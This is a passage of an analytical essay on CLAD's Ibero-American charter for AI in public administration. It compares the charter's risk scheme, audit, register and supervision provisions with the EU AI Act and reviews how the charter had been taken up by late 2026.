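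Before describing the levels, CLAD lists criteria for rating a system: whether its decisions are reversible, whether there are alternative ways to reach them, their "cost or weighting", and their complexity, efficiency and feasibility. It gives no rule for deriving a level from these criteria. Several of them measure whether a system is practical, which has little to do with whether it is dangerous. For example, a nurse can do the triage tool's job, and the tool is cheap and easy to install, so it looks harmless on those criteria. Only the reversibility criterion counts against it, since a patient could die in the waiting room. The list also omits the severity of the harm and the number of people exposed. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is a better starting point for anyone drafting national criteria.

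In practice an official would probably skip the criteria and look for the system among the examples.

The tax chatbot is low-risk if it gives only general information, because people can usually correct a wrong answer before the filing date and can telephone instead. The tax office must tell users that they are talking to a machine and leave them another way to ask. However, the high-risk list includes "public services and benefits", which, read literally, would cover nearly everything an administration does. The definition of high risk narrows this by requiring a possible direct and negative impact on fundamental rights, safety or privacy. The chatbot meets that definition once it opens a taxpayer's file, calculates what she owes or submits her return.

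The triage tool is high-risk because health care is on the list, and the hospital should register it and evaluate it before and after release. It is unclear what the label "acceptable/not acceptable" adds. Presumably a high-risk system is acceptable if it passes its evaluation and unacceptable if it fails, but the text does not specify this or who would decide. A hospital director under pressure to shorten queues would clearly prefer to accept the tool.

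The Charter lists facial recognition as its first example of extreme risk, but it also classes biometric identification, which includes facial recognition, as high-risk. One way to resolve the overlap is to reserve the extreme level for systems that are both real-time and highly invasive, as the opening of the definition suggests. Live facial recognition in a street would then be extreme risk, and a search of recorded footage the next day would be high-risk. But the facial recognition example doesn't include that limit, so on the literal text, a pensioner who unlocks a government app with her face would be using an unacceptable system.

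Social scoring raises a similar difficulty. The extreme level includes scores based on "economic status", while public benefits are in the high level. But means-tested programmes routinely score households by economic status to identify those in poverty. CLAD almost certainly did not intend to condemn programmes such as rent subsidies. A national law would have to distinguish scores used to decide who needs help from scores used to punish people for how they live.

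The charter does not ban even a system that is plainly extreme. The only consequence of the label "not acceptable" is the invitation to national legislatures. A government that voted for the charter could install the street cameras, pass a law with some safeguards and claim that it had accepted the invitation. The wording may have been necessary to get all 23 governments to agree, since some of them use such cameras or would like to.

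### The same systems under the EU AI Act

Only two of CLAD's members, Spain and Portugal, are in the European Union and bound by the AI Act. The Act applies to public authorities as well as companies, except where they use AI exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The charter has no such exemption and lists defence among the areas it covers, so its stated scope is wider.

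Article 5 of the Act now contains ten prohibitions. Some cover practices similar to those in the charter's extreme level but define them more precisely. For example, social scoring is illegal if it leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or bad treatment disproportionate to what the person did, so the ban does not cover ordinary means tests. Other prohibitions have no counterpart in the charter's risk scheme, such as the bans on predicting crimes from a person's profile alone and on inferring emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons.

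The Act forbids the police to use live facial recognition in public spaces except to search for missing people and certain victims, avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or look for suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow it, and a judge or independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In an emergency, the police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop at once and delete the data. They must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment beforehand, and they may not make a decision that harms someone based only on the system's output. The charter calls this use of facial recognition unacceptable in all cases, but the Act still protects residents more because they can enforce it against the police.

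Cameras that a town runs for purposes other than law enforcement fall outside this prohibition but remain subject to data-protection law. In October 2026, Spain's data protection agency (AEPD, 2026) issued warnings to two town councils about video-surveillance projects with AI functions.

The Act sets out the duties for high-risk systems in the most detail. A supplier must manage risks, govern its data, document the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. A public body must supervise the system and, in most cases, assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it. Annex III lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. A supplier who claims an exemption because it believes a listed system poses no significant risk must document its reasons and register the system.

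Few of these duties apply yet. The July amendment postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, as the European Union explains in its recitals. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by a privacy think tank, gives the new high-risk dates, and the Slovenian communications regulator notes in AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the delay does not extend to systems that interact directly with people. The main dates for public bodies and their suppliers are:

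| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| August 2025 | Duties of companies that supply general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to inform people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI-made intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
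| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The tax chatbot's main duty under the AI Act therefore already applies, while the triage tool's does not. If a Spanish hospital installs such a tool this month and nobody significantly changes its design, the Act's high-risk requirements may not apply to it until 2030. In the meantime, the charter's request to evaluate high-risk systems before release is more demanding than the Act, although laws on medical devices and personal data also apply.

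Spanish officials also have newer and more practical advice in the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Guía para la adopción ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), published in November, which explains how the Act applies to public administrations. It sorts systems into prohibited uses, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties and all other systems. The last category improves on the charter, which has no obvious place for a program that sorts an office's incoming mail. The guide also distinguishes between providers, deployers and distributors. A tax office that commissions a chatbot and releases it under its own name is a provider and has heavier duties than an office that uses a finished product, which is a deployer. The charter addresses "administrations" without making this distinction.

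The ministry's guide is more direct than CLAD's charter about human decisions. The first of its four principles is that AI does not replace human decisions and that the final administrative decision always rests with people. Another is that AI must improve services, not merely automate them. Like the charter, the guide is advisory, but it is based on a law with penalties, and it has chapters on procurement and on worked examples.

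Neither the charter's risk levels nor its principles deal with general-purpose models, the large models behind most current chatbots. CLAD mentions text generation in its account of AI's stages of maturity, but the risk scheme rates systems by their use, and a general-purpose model has many uses, from drafting letters to summarising medical files and writing software. The AI Act directly regulates the companies that supply these models. They must give documentation to those who build on the model and publish a summary of the training data, and the suppliers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce wider risks. A Latin American tax office has no such law to rely on, but it could ask for the same documents in its contract, and a supplier that also sells in Europe should already have them.

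## Audits, registers and the state capacity the charter asks for

A supplier's documents are useful only if somebody in the administration can understand them and somebody else can check them against what the system does. Principle c of the charter, on accountability, responsibility and auditability, covers this checking. Chapters 4 and 5 cover expertise, technology and money, and together list many things a state should have before it relies on algorithms.

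### Accountability and audits

Under principle c, everyone involved in designing or using a public AI system must answer for its proper functioning, for respect for human rights and for the charter's other principles. In the rent-subsidy case, that means the supplier that built the model, the municipality that bought it and the official who signs the letters. CLAD does not specify to whom they must answer or how responsibility is divided among them, so a national law would do well to require one named official for each system.

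The principle relies on algorithmic audits, which are periodic examinations of how a system works and what effects it has. It sets no interval between audits and does not require anyone to publish the results. Audits are also meant to "guarantee" accountability, which is optimistic because an audit finds only the faults the auditor's method can detect.

Suppose the municipality refused 2,000 applications last year and an auditor samples 200 of them at random. She compares each refusal with the registers and finds that the model misread 4 files, which suggests about 40 wrongful refusals in the year. If she stopped there, she would probably pass the system. But she then asks the same 200 families for proof of who lives with them and finds 26 wrongful refusals in all, or about 260 in the year. Like the mother of two, the other 22 families were refused because their records were out of date,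 even though the model read them correctly.

CLAD's English version of principle c mistranslates the Spanish, which calls for periodic evaluations of the AI systems "through which the algorithms operate". The English calls for "periodical assessment of AI systems by algorithm operators", which makes the municipality or its supplier the auditor. The Spanish does not say who carries out the audit, so it neither requires nor rules out self-assessment.

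The other error concerns supervisory bodies. The Spanish text says member states will create them *en su caso*, meaning "where appropriate", but the translator wrote "in each case". A reader of the English would think every state had agreed to create one, whereas under the Spanish text a government can conclude that it doesn't need one. These bodies are to concentrate on the public sector, but states may also have them audit private systems, such as a bank's lending model.

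### The register and the supervisory authority

Section 5.4 proposes two institutions to put the principle into practice: a national public register of the algorithms used in the public sector, and a national authority to supervise, audit and evaluate algorithms. It sets no deadline for creating either.

The charter does not specify what an entry should contain, so one that read only "decision support, housing department" would satisfy section 5.4 without being useful. A useful entry for the rent-subsidy model would name the responsible office and the supplier, list the registers the model draws on, explain what the official can change, and give the result of the last audit and an address for complaints.

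The charter is also unclear about which systems belong in the register. Section 5.4 refers to the public sector's algorithms in general, while the risk scheme mentions registration only for high-risk systems. On the broader reading, a tax office would have to register even a chatbot that gives general information. That reading seems to me better for the public, because under the narrower one an agency could keep its own system off the register by classifying it as low-risk.

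The charter has no exception for police or intelligence systems, so a national law would have to decide how much to publish about those.

According to section 5.4, the register and the authority will let people learn the reasons for decisions that algorithmic systems make. A register alone cannot do that, because it describes systems, not individual cases. The mother could learn from it that a model checks addresses, but not that the model had counted a second salary in her flat. To find that out, she would need an explanation from the municipality or an authority that handles individual complaints, and the charter does not give the authority that task.

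Section 5.4 of the charter does not give the supervisory authority any powers. A supervisor that cannot inspect a supplier's model, demand records or suspend a harmful system can do little more than write reports. Criado recommends an independent body, but section 5.4 does not require independence. The charter's list of challenges calls for scrutiny of public authorities' independence from private companies, but a supervisor free of commercial influence may still belong to the ministry whose systems it audits.

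### National strategies and lead agencies

Section 4.1 asks each country for a national AI strategy, with one part for society as a whole and another for the administration. The general part should cover the democratic values at stake, the country's approach to data, the industries it wants to promote, research, skills and the groups most affected. One of its aims is "algorithmic autonomy" from third parties. CLAD does not define the term, but it presumably means less dependence on foreign technology. (The English version adds some confusion by turning governance "mediated" by algorithms into governance "measured" by them.)

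The part on the administration is closer to a work plan. It covers infrastructure, analytical capacity, leadership, trained staff and a model for auditing public algorithms, and CLAD wants the strategy to address the money and organisation that projects need. This last requirement is the most useful in the section, because a finance ministry can easily postpone an audit body that the strategy promises without a budget line.

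Under section 5.7, a national body should lead the work. It may be an existing digital government agency within the presidency or a ministry such as finance, but it must work with the administrative reform units, which CLAD calls an "indispensable" ally. CLAD has an interest here, since administrative reform is its own field, but the advice is still sound. A digital agency can connect the rent-subsidy model to the tax register, while the reform unit is more likely to ask whether the official has time to check the model's recommendations.

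The charter does not say whether the lead agency may also be the supervisor. Combining the two roles would save money in a small country, but an agency that has spent two years promoting a system will find it hard to recommend switching it off.

### Open systems, shared data and regional languages

Section 5.2 promotes infrastructure based on open architectures, whose parts connect through published interfaces so that a buyer can replace one part without replacing everything. CLAD wants public managers to control how the systems develop and to remain neutral between present and future suppliers. If the municipality wants to change supplier after four years, it will need its data in a usable format, the records of past decisions and documentation that a competitor can follow. It has to secure these in the original contract, because the supplier has little reason to provide them afterwards.

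The same section calls for public algorithms to be "transparent, open" and robust against attack. These aims can conflict. If a tax office publishes the exact rules it uses to select returns for inspection, some taxpayers will arrange their returns to avoid being selected. The office could publish the types of data it uses and its error rates while giving the full rules only to an auditor, but the charter does not mention this option.

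Section 5.6 covers interoperability, the ability of different organisations and systems to work together for agreed purposes. The charter distinguishes its technical, semantic and organisational elements. For the rent subsidy, the municipality's computers must be able to query the tax register (technical), both offices must mean the same thing by "household" (semantic), and somebody must be responsible for correcting an error that appears in both (organisational). Improving the connections without making anyone responsible for corrections could make the mother's situation worse, because her old address would reach more offices and she would have to correct it in each.

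CLAD places language under the semantic element and wants governments to look after Spanish, Portuguese and the region's other languages so that AI does not develop with lasting imbalances between them. These imbalances matter because a chatbot that works well in Spanish but badly in an indigenous language gives some citizens a worse public service. However, the charter includes no minimum quality standard and no call for agencies to test their systems in each language they serve.

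### Managers, staff and funding

Section 5.8 calls for managers with "hybrid" skills, who can lead people and machines together and know something about algorithm design. CLAD expects AI to take over repetitive, "less valuable" decisions so that managers can focus on work that creates more public value. Managers who follow this section should be careful about which decisions they call less valuable, because a rent-subsidy decision that is repetitive for the municipality is one of the most important of the year for the family.

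According to section 5.9, most public employees will keep their jobs and work alongside AI, although some tasks of low public value will gradually disappear. Employees should combine new digital skills with solid knowledge of the humanities, society and ethics. CLAD wants the changes to be agreed and as widely supported as possible, but it does not say who should agree to them. The section does not mention unions or any protection against dismissal.

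The second chapter's list of challenges includes invasive monitoring of public employees, which CLAD proposes to correct by regulating algorithms in all aspects of employment. The risk scheme supports this proposal because it lists the organisation of work as high-risk, so an agency should register and evaluate software that monitors its staff. These checks also protect applicants. If a program ranks officials by the number of files they close, the official who stops to telephone the mother about her address will rank below the one who accepts every recommendation.

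Section 5.10 covers funding. Its title means "cross-cutting enablers", but the English version translates it as "cross-cutting skills". The section recognises that projects need investment and suggests sharing costs between administrations, between countries and with multilateral bodies. It accepts partnerships with companies if strategic capacities stay in public hands. It does not estimate the cost or create a fund, which is a serious gap for the small municipalities that the charter singles out for attention.

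### How prepared officials thought they were

Criado's survey of the national heads of administrative modernisation gives some idea of the starting point. It had 15 questions and ran online between 8 May and 10 June 2023, with a promise of anonymity. All 15 officials who received it replied. Criado describes them as covering the whole region, but CLAD has more than 15 members even without counting the European ones, and he does not explain the difference.

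The officials rated statements about their own national administrations from 1 (no agreement) to 7 (full agreement):

| Statement | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership is at the level needed to develop AI | 3.60 | 1.99 |
| Technological infrastructure is adequate | 2.73 | 1.53 |
| The administration gives AI enough importance | 2.67 | 1.59 |
| Staff skills are adequate | 2.40 | 1.06 |
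| Legislation covers AI in the administration | 2.13 | 1.55 |
| The budget is adequate | 2.07 | 1.58 |
| The administration has implemented AI well and is at the forefront | 2.07 | 1.58 |

Every average is below 4, the middle of the scale. Criado writes that none exceeds 3, but his own figure for leadership does. The small gaps between items mean little because there were only 15 respondents. One official answering one point higher would account for the difference between legislation and budget.

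When asked what prevented the use of AI, 11 of the 15 officials chose regulation, 10 the digital divide, 9 the budget, 8 the governance framework and 8 administrative culture. Only 2 chose control by suppliers, although the charter gives considerable attention to independence from them. Perhaps few administrations had bought enough AI by 2023 to feel dependent on their suppliers.

The officials were enthusiastic about AI in general. They gave 6.27 to being fully open to its introduction, and expected large benefits for digitalisation (6.67) and productivity (6.47), but smaller ones for equity (4.80) and citizen participation (4.53). They gave only 2.53 to the statement that government use of AI will reinforce prejudice against minorities and other disadvantaged groups. This score reflects what officials believed and is not evidence that the risk was low. The charter puts eliminating bias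 first in its list of challenges. Some respondents may have disagreed with the statement because they intended to prevent the problem, but an official who does not expect bias is less likely to pay for an audit that looks for it.

Criado acknowledges that the study is descriptive, has few cases and may have the biases common to questionnaires. The answers are also self-reports from one person per country, and because they are anonymous, nobody can compare them with a particular country's laws or budget. The survey came before the vote on the charter, so it can serve as a baseline but cannot show whether the charter changed anything.

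### Uptake by late 2026

Spain has the clearest example of a supervisory authority. The Spanish digital ministry's website describes its agency, AESIA, as the first in Europe for supervising AI, and also lists a bill on the good use and governance of AI (digital.gob.es, 2026). This matches what section 5.4 proposes, but it is poor evidence of the charter's influence, because the EU's AI Act requires Spain to supervise AI anyway, and Criado was already citing the Spanish authority in 2024 as an example for Latin America to follow.

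The ministry's examples of international initiatives that Spain has led include the 2023 Ibero-American charter of digital rights, but not CLAD's AI charter. The omission may not mean much, because a list of Spain's own initiatives would have little reason to include a CLAD text.

Several Latin American countries had national AI strategies before the charter was approved in November 2023, so the charter cannot have produced them. Criado cites a 2022 count by the OECD and the development bank CAF that found almost ten countries with such strategies. In his judgement, only Uruguay and perhaps Colombia had a specific and advanced plan for the public sector.

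No national law or strategy is known to credit the charter as the source of one of its provisions. Such documents may exist, since states have no duty to report to CLAD, but a citation alone would be weak evidence of influence, because drafters often list every international text on a subject in a preamble and then copy their rules from only one of them. A drafting record would be better evidence, as would a law that reproduced something peculiar to the charter, such as the label "acceptable/not acceptable" for high-risk systems. A general commitment to transparency or human oversight could just as easily come from UNESCO, the OECD or the EU.

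### The AI alliance of November 2026

The Ibero-American AI alliance's three areas of work resemble parts of the charter, but it is difficult to tell whether the charter influenced them. According to Europa Press, countries will cooperate on data, language models and computing capacity. Each country will decide what data to share and on what terms, so the data will not go into one regional database. For computing, they plan to match existing capacity with the projects that need it rather than build a new regional facility.

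The work on Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages is close to section 5.6 of the charter, and the sharing of resources is close to section 5.10. But the assets La Prensa names for the alliance are earlier language models and AI services: ALIA in Spain, AMALIA in Portugal, Latam GPT in Chile and SoberanIA in Brazil. No reference to the charter has been found in the alliance's founding text. None of the three areas covers registers, audit programmes or supervisory authorities, so the alliance would strengthen the capacity to build AI more than to check it.

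CLAD had a part in the ministers' meeting that launched the alliance. The ministers also approved non-binding standards, drawn up by the data protection network and CLAD, on data protection and on identification and interoperability in digital government. The interoperability standards fit section 5.6 of the charter, but that section refers to an older Ibero-American strategy on the subject, so the standards may be based more on that strategy than on the charter.

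Twenty countries took part in the alliance's launch, with voluntary contributions of up to 500,000 euros a year, in money or in kind, according to ABC Color's *Iberoamérica crea una alianza para impulsar una inteligencia artificial propia* (2026). If that limit applies to each country and all twenty contributed the full amount, the alliance would have 10 million euros a year. That could pay for shared data and for adapting existing models to regional languages, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of training a leading model from scratch.

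Argentina and Paraguay did not join the alliance. Argentina belongs to CLAD, whose council approved the charter unanimously, but a new government took office there three weeks after that vote. Argentina's absence shows that a government's support for regional cooperation on AI can change while the texts its predecessors approved stay the same, but it does not amount to a rejection of the charter.

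According to Diario Co Latino's *La XXX Cumbre Iberoamericana reafirma el multilateralismo ante un mundo de incertidumbre* (2026), the heads of state and government approved a Declaration of Madrid at their summit in the city on 4 and 5 November. Ministers had signed a separate declaration of the same name two days earlier. In *La cumbre del relanzamiento iberoamericano*, Ruiz Devesa (2026) judges the summit a success overall but warns that many of its measures still await implementation. Whether the leaders formally adopted the alliance is unconfirmed. If they did, each country must still decide whether to join and what to contribute.
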